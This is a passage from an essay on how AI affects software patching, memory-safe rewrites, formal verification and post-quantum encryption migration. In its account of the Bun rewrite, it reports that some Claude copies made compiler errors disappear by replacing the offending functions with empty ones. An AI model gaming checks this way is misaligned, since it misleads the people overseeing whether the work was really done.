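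| November 13 | Workday | Payroll and timekeeping services | Backup systems unexpectedly wrote to live databases |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Transfers through the payment service Zelle | A software bug in hardware on the bank's premises |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified internal network | A patch for the PHP flaws |
| November 17 | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |

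Hochstein put off summarizing Microsoft's report because it was so detailed. He also listed outages at Anthropic, United Airlines and Marriott, for which he found little or no explanation.

Wall Street executives and the NSA told Congress that the outages were related to fixing vulnerabilities. Hochstein notes that the NSA's outage was the only one explicitly reported to involve such work. The executives may know things that their companies have not published, and their claim is consistent with the public explanations, since a "software bug" or an "internal update" could be part of a security patch. But blaming AI-driven patching is also convenient for a company after an outage, because it makes a mistake look like a side effect of being careful.

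Two of the explanations for the outages don't involve hurried patching. Workday's trouble began with its disaster recovery systems, and the FAA's current theory involves a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA's network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Nothing in the FAA's explanation suggests that the router was chosen for security reasons, though it could have been.

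A cluster of outages also draws attention to failures that would otherwise have gone almost unnoticed. Few people outside the hotel business would have heard about Marriott's sign-in trouble in a quiet week. Nobody can tell from six days of headlines whether patching made outages more common. That would require comparing failure rates before and after the flood of patches, and separating the changes that fixed vulnerabilities from all the others.

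The NSA's case is still a clear example of a defensive measure causing harm. Its network slowed 27 days after PHP released the October patches, so the agency was either installing them late or installing a later correction. Neither explanation suggests reckless haste, and a patch can cause trouble even when the organization installing it has had weeks to prepare.

### Testing, staged rollout and rollback

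The best-known example of an update going wrong came from CrowdStrike, a security company. On July 19, 2024, it sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its protective software. The file was meant to help detect new kinds of attack, and CrowdStrike sent such files to all its customers at once to protect them quickly. A bug in the program that checked these files let the error through. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it had already crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

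Organizations have three main ways to prevent this. They can test an update on spare machines before installing it on important ones. They can install it in stages, starting with a small group of machines and watching for problems. They can also prepare a rollback, which returns a machine to the previous version.

Testing catches errors that appear on a machine like the test machine, but it is worse at finding those that depend on an unusual combination of programs or on heavy use. A website may work on a spare server with one visitor and fail with ten thousand. If a company runs its payroll program once a month, a test in the first week may not reveal that an update has broken it.

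Staging limits the damage from faults that tests miss. Suppose an organization updates 1% of its machines immediately, another 9% a day later and the rest the day after that. If a serious fault appears on the first day, it reaches 1% of the machines instead of all of them. At CrowdStrike's scale, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. After the failure, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

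This schedule delays the patch by an average of 1.9 days per machine. That hardly matters to an organization that takes 43 days to finish patching. But with automatic updates and a half-life of one day, a machine that gets the patch waits about 1.4 days on average, so staging would more than double its exposure. Fast updaters therefore have to choose between longer exposure to attack and a higher risk of outages, while slow ones could add careful staging and still become much faster by cutting other delays.

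Whether delaying a patch is worthwhile depends on how soon attacks will come and how likely the patch is to break something. In hindsight, website owners could probably have spent two days testing the PHP patch without being hacked, since nobody had confirmed a successful attack by October 23. But on October 21 they couldn't know that the exploits circulating online would fail. An owner who took the site offline and tested the patch before bringing it back avoided both risks but lost a day's service.

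Rolling back a security patch brings back the flaw it fixed. Rollback also requires a machine that works well enough to accept the old version. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty file had crashed could not stay running long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. The repairs took days, although the file had spread in little over an hour.

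Recovery systems also need testing, and a test can cause an outage. News reports traced Workday's outage to a test of its backup systems. An organization that never tests its backups avoids this kind of failure, but may discover during a real emergency that they don't work.

### What AI can shorten

AI has already shortened the work before a patch reaches users. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system that searches for flaws, confirms them and writes patches without human help. In one run, it confirmed and wrote patches for 948 Linux flaws that would let someone with limited access to a machine gain more access. The run cost $1.2 million in computing, or about $1,270 per flaw.

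A large organization may need a lot of human labor to install patches, even after a cheap AI search for flaws. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Mythos. Working eight hours a day at an assumed $100 an hour, they would cost $800,000 a day, so OpenAI's entire run cost about as much as a day and a half of their work. The comparison is crude, because a bank's systems are not the Linux kernel and the contractors' actual pay may be quite different.

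AI could take over much of that labor. An agent can search thousands of servers for copies of PHP, including forgotten ones. It can check a website's code for features that a new version has removed, write tests, and compare the site's behavior before and after the update. During a staged rollout, it can watch error messages from the first machines and stop the rollout within minutes if something looks wrong. This would shorten the half-life, and better tests would make a hurried update less dangerous.

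Some waiting would remain, because some faults appear only under heavy use or at the end of the month, and finding them takes either real use or a very good imitation of it. The FAA's router, if it was the cause, disrupted a network that connected many other machines, and few organizations can afford a copy of such a network for testing. A manager also has to accept the risk that the service may stop. An AI agent with permission to change every server could spread its own mistake as widely as CrowdStrike spread its faulty file.

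The larger gain may come from making old websites easier to update. Adapting one to a supported version of PHP is tedious work that an owner might put off for years, and AI agents are good at changing large amounts of code. If the job took an afternoon and cost a few dollars, many owners who now avoid updates could start accepting them automatically. The appliances would still depend on their manufacturers, and abandoned websites have no owner to ask for the work.

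## Rewriting software and proving it correct

Millions of servers needed the PHP patches because the flaws had been in released software for years. If a developer removes a flaw before release, there is no exposure window and nobody has to install a patch. The strongest case for fast defense is that AI could help developers remove whole classes of flaws before release, instead of patching flaws one at a time.

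### Finding the flaws first

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin expects the "endgame" of computer security to strongly favor defenders. He argues that while only attackers have a superhuman flaw-finding AI, they will find plenty to exploit, but once developers have one too, they can run it on every change to their code and find all the flaws before release. He says many security professionals believe instead that the best anyone can do is patch bugs quickly and stockpile secret flaws as a deterrent.

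Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that finding a flaw is enough is nearly right for unreleased code, which the developer can simply correct.

Buterin's direct evidence is thin. He cites a decline in bugs per 1,000 lines of code, taken from an AI-generated survey, and the spread of sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it can't harm the rest of the machine. He acknowledges most experts are less optimistic. But he has a good reply to anyone who accepts the premises of *AI 2027*: if a hundred million superintelligent AIs can't produce code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario supposes.

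Buterin makes two exceptions. The first is flaws that arise because it is hard to say exactly what people want. For example, a bank's website may reset a password for anyone who knows the customer's birthday, just as its designers specified. The second is code that nobody considers critical to security. Developers will probably use AI to write more of this code instead of making it safer. He thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive.

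The second exception is hard to limit because developers often can't tell which code is critical. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python* (2026) describes a flaw in software that unpacks files compressed in the Brotli format. Several widely used programs for running websites included the same decoder, and in at least one of them an attacker could use the flaw to run their own code. The decoder is critical, even though unpacking files seems a minor job, because many servers use it on data from strangers.

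### Memory-safe languages

Developers can also choose a programming language that rules out certain mistakes. In the older languages C and C++, programmers decide when to reserve and release the memory that holds a program's data. If a program writes past the end of the memory it reserved, or uses memory it has already released, an attacker may be able to put data there and take control. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team each traced about 70% of their serious security flaws to such mistakes.

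Memory-safe languages prevent most memory errors. Python and Java manage memory automatically while a program runs, which slows the program somewhat. Rust does much of the checking before the program runs. Its compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, rejects code that could use memory after releasing it. Programmers can bypass some of the checks in sections marked "unsafe", which they need to work with hardware or C libraries.

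The best long-term evidence comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. According to Google, memory-safety mistakes accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code alone. Old code is less of a problem because people have already found many of its flaws. Google estimated that five-year-old code had between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

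The yearly number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share fell partly because other kinds of flaw became more common, which kept Android's total at around 20 vulnerabilities a month. Memory-safety flaws were the most dangerous kind, making up about a third of Android's vulnerabilities in 2022 but 86% of the critical ones.

By late 2025 Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Android's Rust code, and had fixed it before release. It estimated the rate for C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines. Rust code was also quicker to produce, because Google had to undo changes about a quarter as often as in C++ and spent 25% less time reviewing them. But memory-safety bugs took six years to fall from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to under 20%, because Google was replacing risky code only as it wrote new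 features.

### Bun and GitHub

Rewriting old code would be faster, but developers used to consider it a terrible idea. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains how a rewrite estimated at nine months could take 18 months or more. While one team rewrote the program, others kept adding features to the old version, and the new version then needed those too.

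*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's AI, Claude, translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust over 11 days in May 2026. The code was for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Sumner, Bun's creator, had written it in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. He was the only engineer supervising the translation, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Claude's work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product.

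Sumner and Claude began with a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, which they tried on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Early on, some copies interfered with each other's files. Others removed compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones, until Sumner changed their instructions.

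Bun's existing tests made the work much easier to check. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on the new version unchanged, and they made more than a million checks. Sumner accepted the new code into the project once it passed them all on six types of computer.

By July the team knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced and the tests had missed, and had fixed them all. It had also fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig version, ranging from crashes to help text in the wrong color. Many of the new faults came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Claude had copied an old mistake from the Zig code and left in a temporary limit that made the mistake easier to trigger. The Rust version crashed, whereas the old version would have written outside its memory on Mac and Linux computers, which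 is much more useful to an attacker.

After the merge, the team put Bun through 11 rounds of AI security review. It also started continuous fuzzing, feeding the program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes. These results are encouraging, but the team reported them itself, and most of the reported bugs concern stability. The results don't measure how many vulnerabilities an attacker could still find.

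GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, did a larger rewrite more cautiously. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, AI agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust that now run GitHub's own coding agent. The work took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 in AI fees. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led it, and teammates reviewed the code and built the connections to other software, but no human read all of it. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) adds that the team worked in 128 steps and kept releasing new versions throughout. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents.

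GitHub's rewrite is better evidence of the cost of rewriting software than of the security benefits, because the old version was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe. The main reported gain was speed.

Bun's rewrite cost about 31 cents per line of the original. At that price, rewriting a billion lines would cost about $310 million in AI fees. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that proposed replacing a billion lines of C and C++ by 2030, at a million lines per engineer per month. Sumner exceeded that rate, but the post calls it dangerously naive to think a few engineers could modernize a program of several million lines in months. Much old software has no test suite like Bun's, and its owners may not know everything it does, which makes checking a rewrite harder than writing it. Suiche (2026), in *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in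 38 minutes*, likewise argues that whether AI rewrites critical infrastructure will depend on verification.

### Proof instead of testing

Tests can cover only some of the situations a program might face. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Formal verification covers every input. It requires a specification, which states exactly what the program should do, and a mathematical proof that the program always does it. Another program, called a proof checker, confirms every step of the proof.

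Writing proofs suits AI well, because a wrong proof does no harm if the checker rejects it. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, or even read the proof. That partly answers Kokotajlo's worry about a hostile AI supplying defective defenses, and it could spare maintainers some of the reviewing that slowed down AI-written patches. But people still have to trust the checker and make sure the specification correctly describes what the software should do.

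The best-known verified program is seL4, a small kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported its proof in 2009. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were spent on proof work specific to seL4 and the rest on tools and methods that others could reuse. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code before verification, which then found another 144.

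At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, proving a program as long as the old version of Bun correct would take nearly 700 person-years. Developers can avoid much of this work by verifying only the part that keeps the other parts isolated from each other. In a DARPA project, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers who started with control of one part of its computer could not break into the critical parts.

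AI could reduce the labor further. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean, where they had to write more of the proof themselves. Most of the programs were short. But on an older Dafny test, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

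Results on real software are harder to compare with the person-years of work on seL4. In early 2026 a system called AutoReal proved about half of 660 theorems from the seL4 project, up from 27% in an earlier attempt by other researchers. But seL4's engineers had already done a large part of the work by figuring out which theorems to prove. Their proofs had also been public for years, so the model may have learned from some of them.

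In another project that year, Kim Morrison, who helps develop Lean, had Claude write a new version of the compression library zlib in Lean. Claude also proved that unpacking compressed data always returns the original. A few years earlier, this would have been substantial work for specialists.

### What a proof leaves out

A specification can be correct but incomplete. For example, if it requires a sorting program to return a list in order but not to keep the original items, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. AI can help write specifications, but this was still difficult for it in 2025. On the VERINA benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a correct and complete specification only 51% of the time. Newer models should do much better, but no checker can verify that a specification matches what people meant, which is Buterin's first exception.

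Reading the specification can also be a lot of work. seL4's had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as its C code. Some important properties can be stated much more briefly, such as the one Morrison's project proved about zlib.

Programs also depend on code outside the proof. Kiran Gopinathan, a programming-language researcher, fuzzed Morrison's version of zlib and found no memory errors in the verified code. He found one in the software that runs Lean programs, and a way to crash an unverified part that reads archives. Earlier, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems, all in the specifications, the verification tools or the code connecting the systems to the outside world.

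Software rewritten in Rust can still have security flaws. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI tools found memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries. Some of these bugs could affect a program even if its author had written no unsafe code. In July, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in unsafe sections. Bun also still relies on large C and C++ libraries, which is why the Brotli flaw could affect it in October, five months after the rewrite.

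Compilers can also introduce flaws into correct source code. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) describes two faults in the compiler of a widely used sandbox, either of which could let a malicious program escape. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Researchers later checked the machine code itself, so the proof no longer relies on the compiler, but it still relies on the hardware. In 2018 the Spectre and Meltdown flaws showed that processors could leak secrets even when the software was correct.

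Buterin wants manufacturers to design critical chips so that people can verify them. AI could help with the design and the proofs, but somebody would still have to make the chips and replace the old ones, so the defense would no longer depend on software alone.

AI may also add flaws by adding code. If it makes developers' code ten times safer per line but they write twenty times as much, the number of flaws doubles. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists several companies that are rewriting their software now that AI has made rewriting cheap. Shopify, for example, is replacing the shared code of its mobile apps with separate versions for Apple and Android phones, which gives it two sets of code to protect. Buterin predicted this behavior in his second exception.

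Bun shows how hard it is to keep up with so much code. Lockwood (2026) found in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that unmerged changes from the project's AI bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days in July. Piirainen reported in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the project had more than 5,000 open proposals from all sources by mid-August. Many may be useful fixes, but they don't protect anyone until the team accepts them.

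### From rewritten code to users

Writing and testing Bun's new code took much less time than getting it to everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 3 | Rewrite begins | 0 |
| May 14 | New code passes all tests and joins the project | 11 |
| June 17 | Anthropic's Claude Code starts using it | 45 |
| August 20 | First stable release | 109 |
| October 30 | The hosting company Trigger.dev offers it to customers | 180 |

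Sumner had announced the stable release for July 7, but it slipped repeatedly, and not only because of the rewrite. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists many new features in the same release. Still, the 11 days of translation and testing were only 6% of the time until Trigger.dev's customers could choose the new version. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) gave a retirement date for the old version, which some customers were still using.

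Deployment can be much faster when one company controls the updates. Claude Code moved to the rewritten Bun 34 days after the merge, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. In July, more than a month before the stable release, the programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Claude Code on his computer. Trigger.dev waited for the stable release and then took another 71 days to switch.

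Rewriting software also helps less when many owners never install the new version, as happened with PHP. If a rewrite removes 70% of a program's serious flaws but owners replace only half the installed copies, the average copy has 35% fewer serious flaws. AI can't improve that figure by rewriting the program faster.

One large advantage of a rewrite over patches is that owners need to install it only once. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws a year, and an organization takes 43 days to patch each one. Its exposure windows add up to 430 days a year. If a memory-safe version prevents seven of those flaws, the total falls to 129 days, even if the organization patches no faster. The organization can also schedule the move for a quiet week, because no attack is forcing the timing. AI therefore helps mostly with design and verification, but it also helps with deployment because slow organizations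 have fewer emergencies to handle.

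## Replacing the encryption that protects the internet

The owner of a server can install a rewritten program at any time, but nobody can replace encryption on their own, because two computers can exchange secrets only if both support the same method. Browsers can get a new method through an automatic update, but a chip with the old method built in may have to keep using it until someone replaces the chip. The migration to new encryption includes both software updates and chip replacements, and it became much more urgent in December 2026.

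Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key while others listen, then use it to scramble what they send. Digital signatures, a related tool, let anyone check where a message or program came from and that nobody has changed it. Most of the internet uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography for both jobs. Their security depends on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could reverse them. Nobody has announced such a computer, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. These "post-quantum" methods run on ordinary computers and rely on problems that no known quantum method solves efficiently.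 *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) mentions warnings from Microsoft and others that a code-breaking quantum computer could appear within five years.

### The findings of December 2026

The first serious new threat to the old methods may have come from AI instead. On December 2, the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In their joint statement, they said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use and that there was no immediate threat (Martin,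 2026, *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*).

On December 5 the companies identified themselves as Anthropic and OpenAI. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a program's code won't remove them, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to finish replacing the encryption in their own systems several years from now. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

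On November 30, Anthropic had published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards, and some early reports connected the warning to those papers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the NSA's notice as a response to them, but the companies said in their statement that the secret weaknesses are unrelated to the papers.

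The secrecy led to a lot of guessing, which *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, looked at which algorithms the NSA wanted operators to remove and inferred that the attack might work on ordinary computers against common 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

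Schneier added that cryptographers, unlike most people, call a method "broken" if there is any attack clearly faster than the best one its designers allowed for, even if the attack needs more computing power than anybody has. Schneier's source could therefore be right even though the experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

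### Official schedules

Governments had planned for a much slower change. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026), a final report published on October 27, sets out NIST's approach. NIST will discourage the use of RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and forbid them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Thirty-seven days after the report, NIST (2026) called on organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. It also promised to publish earlier dates soon, according to Soghoian.

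| Organization | Schedule before December | Position by December 7 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Discourage old methods after 2030, forbid them after 2035 | Earlier dates to follow soon |
| White House | In the most important federal systems, replace key exchange by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031 | No new dates reported |
| NSA, for national security systems | Buy only post-quantum products from January 1, 2027, and use the new methods almost everywhere by the end of 2031 | Faster switch urged, with the same purchasing date |
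| Britain's NCSC | Finish planning by 2028, the most important changes by 2031 and the rest by 2035 | Faster switch urged for sensitive systems, with no new dates reported |
| Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft | Finish in 2029 | No new overall date reported |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish in several years | Finish in the first half of 2027 |

The White House dates come from a June 2026 executive order. Otto writes that the order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but Coker, whose account is more detailed, writes that the 2030 deadline applies only to "high value assets" and "high impact systems", with an extra year for signatures.

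Anthropic and OpenAI gave themselves less than seven months to migrate, while some official schedules run for another nine years. This is partly because the AI companies are young, write much of their own software and have few old machines, whereas a government schedule has to allow for the slowest system in the slowest department. Eight large companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) but set no common deadline.

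### Key exchange, and data that somebody has already recorded

Key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, is moving quickly to post-quantum methods. Chrome began using one by default in spring 2024, and other browsers followed. Cloudflare had already turned on its side of the exchange, so for the millions of websites behind its servers, a browser update was enough, and hardly any users had to do anything. By Cloudflare's count, the protected share of web traffic from people (as opposed to bots) rose from 29% at the start of 2025 to 52% in early December.

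Browsers generally combine the new method with an older elliptic-curve one, so an eavesdropper has to break both. If the December findings do break the older method, these connections are still safe as long as the new one remains unbroken. About half of that traffic therefore had this defense a year before the public heard of the attack. Engineers had built it to protect against a different threat, quantum computers. Many website operators have yet to turn it on, and Google is urging them to.

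The early start matters because encryption, unlike most software defenses, is vulnerable to attackers who record scrambled data today and keep it until they can read it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Switching to new encryption later can't protect data already recorded, because the attacker's copy contains both the scrambled messages and the old key exchange that protects them.

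The cryptographer Michele Mosca described the danger with a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data has to stay secret, *y* the years until the migration is complete, and *z* the years until attackers can break the old method. Some data will become readable too soon if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's medical records must stay private for 30 years and switching to new encryption takes four years. The last records sent under the old encryption are safe only if attackers can't break it for at least 34 years. If AI cuts the switch to one year, that requirement falls only to 31 years. The faster switch would reduce the number of future records at risk by three quarters, if the hospital sends them at a steady rate, but it wouldn't protect records that spies have already collected.

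Modern browsers make a new key for each connection, so an attacker may have to break every recorded conversation separately. If breaking each one takes a lot of computing, the attacker will probably target diplomats and weapons designers rather than online shoppers. A password stolen this way is also useless if its owner has since changed it.

### Certificates

Signatures don't have the recording problem. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the old method, so a switch completed just before the first practical attack would give full protection. But signatures are harder to replace, because everyone who checks them has to support the new method.

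A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. The browser checks that authority's key against a second certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that comes with the browser. On December 3, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027, Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use the elliptic curve P-256. Google did not explain why it had singled out that curve. Mozilla also announced a move away from a widely used elliptic-curve standard, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

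Authorities' keys are a sensible place to start because someone who cracks one can impersonate almost any website, whereas cracking a website's own key only lets them impersonate that site. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) finds that about one in four unexpired certificates depends on a P-256 authority. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline anyway, and most site owners will get a suitable replacement at their next automatic renewal. The authorities have to do most of the work, some of it within two weeks of the announcement.

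Google gave 102 days' notice. That deadline is feasible because browsers already accept the substitutes and certificates no longer last for years. Browser makers had pushed through the shorter lifetimes long before they knew of this problem. But the substitutes are RSA and P-384, a larger elliptic curve, and a quantum computer could break either of them. Chrome's rule is therefore an emergency measure, and certificate authorities will have to replace the same keys again.

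Websites can't yet get post-quantum certificates that ordinary browsers trust, partly because the new signatures are so large. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes, while the smallest version of the main new standard uses 2,420 bytes per signature and 1,312 per public key. Opening a secure connection typically involves five signatures and two public keys, so the total would grow from 448 bytes to 14,724, about 33 times as much.

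Merkle tree certificates are one way around this. An authority gathers many certificates into a tree of short digital fingerprints and signs only the top. Each website sends the few fingerprints that connect its certificate to the top. For a tree of a million certificates, that is about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. Browser makers, certificate authorities and server software developers have to agree on the format first. Google says different companies' versions are being tested together and expects the certificates to be available "very early" in 2027.

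### Chips, cards and coins

Old hardware is even harder to upgrade. Many computers and phones check the first software they run at startup with a public key stored permanently in a chip at the factory. If the chip can check only the old kind of signature, no update can add support for the new one. Operators often expect a communications satellite to work for 15 years. They can't send a technician to replace a part, but they can upload new software if the designers left room for it. Some industrial controllers stay in service even longer than satellites.

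Banks have issued more than 12 billion payment cards with chips. Many of these cards use RSA to prove to a terminal that they are genuine when the terminal is offline. If banks started issuing post-quantum cards tomorrow, the last of the old ones might not expire for five years, and shops would need terminals that accept both kinds in the meantime. The risk is limited because banks usually approve payments online using secret keys they share with the card, and quantum computers threaten that kind of encryption much less.

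In its notice, the NSA tells operators to identify equipment that they can't update and decide what to do about it first, according to Otto. Owners can sometimes keep this equipment by putting a newer device in front of it to encrypt everything that leaves the building. They still have to buy and install the new device, but that is a much smaller job than replacing a power station's controls.

Bitcoin has no manufacturer or government to set a date for replacing its signatures. Owners prove that coins are theirs with signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, though not P-256. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's price fell dramatically after the American warning. The people who run the network would have to agree on a new signature, and then owners would have to move their coins to new addresses. Jamie Pont and colleagues at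 the University of Kent estimated in 2024 that the moves alone would take at least 76 days, even if the network processed nothing else. Owners who have lost their keys can't move their coins, so those coins would stay exposed permanently.

### How long SHA-1 took

The world has retired a weak cryptographic method before. SHA-1 computes a file's hash, or fingerprint. A digital signature signs the fingerprint, so if an attacker can make two files with the same fingerprint, a signature on the harmless one is also valid for the harmful one. In February 2005, the Chinese mathematician Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced a way to find such a pair in about 2⁶⁹ steps instead of the expected 2⁸⁰. This was about 2,000 times faster, which was enough for cryptographers to call SHA-1 broken, but the attack still required too much computation to carry out.

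| Date | Event | Years since the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | NIST publishes the replacement, SHA-2 | −2.5 |
| February 2005 | Wang and colleagues announce their attack | 0 |
| November 2013 | Microsoft sets dates for rejecting SHA-1 certificates | 8.8 |
| January 2016 | Public certificate authorities stop issuing them | 10.9 |
| January 2017 | Chrome stops accepting them | 11.9 |
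| February 2017 | Researchers produce two files with the same fingerprint | 12.0 |
| End of 2030 | NIST's deadline for the last federal uses | 25.9 |

SHA-1's replacement existed before the attack did, so none of the delay came from designing it. Almost nine of the twelve years passed before a major software company set a deadline with consequences for missing it. The transition then sped up. In the last months before the deadline, the share of Firefox's secure connections that used SHA-1 certificates fell from 3.5% in May 2016 to 0.8% in October, according to Mozilla.

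The payment company Worldpay missed the January 2016 cutoff because more than 10,000 of its card terminals couldn't handle the new certificates. Mozilla let a certificate authority issue Worldpay a few more of the old certificates so that shops could keep taking cards.

Browser makers have become much quicker. Google first announced its plan to phase out SHA-1 certificates in September 2014, more than 28 months before Chrome rejected them. Its notice for P-256 is less than one-eighth as long. Researchers took twelve years to turn the theoretical attack on SHA-1 into a practical one, which they showed about four weeks after Chrome stopped accepting the certificates. That slow migration finished in time by luck, but another one will not if AI can make the same kind of progress in months.

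### What AI can shorten

AI can help most by finding where organizations use encryption, because many of them don't know. An agent can search code, settings, certificates and network traffic for the old methods. One forgotten use can be enough for an attacker. Researchers had broken MD5, an older hash function, by 2004, but in 2012 the spy program Flame could still pose as a genuine Microsoft update because one of the company's certificate systems still used MD5.

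Agents can also change the code. Many programs leave encryption to a shared library, so the change may be only a few lines. It is harder where a programmer reserved exactly 64 bytes for a signature that now needs 2,420. When Chrome turned on post-quantum key exchange in 2024, some firewalls and servers dropped the connection because the browser's first message no longer fit into a single network packet. Testing catches some of these problems, and AI can run thousands of tests, but only on equipment that somebody has available.

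Suppose a company needs 12 months to inventory its encryption, 12 to change and test its code, and 36 to replace hardware and wait for suppliers. If AI makes the first two stages ten times faster, the total falls from 60 months to 38.4. A company with no hardware to replace or suppliers to wait for would go from 24 months to 2.4. This could help explain why two AI companies plan to finish in 2027 while governments talk about the 2030s, though neither company has said how much of its migration it expects AI to do.

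AI won't make a bank's customers replace their cards sooner or persuade competing companies to agree on a certificate format. Government buyers also often need a laboratory to certify encryption products, which can take more than a year. Skipping these steps has its own risks. Soghoian worries about a rush like the one to correct dates in old software before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing that programmers had then.

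AI can also test the replacements before everyone depends on them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Claude Mythos Preview helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was using HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued that the middle of a migration is the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless it breaks all the candidates (quoted in Willison, 2026).

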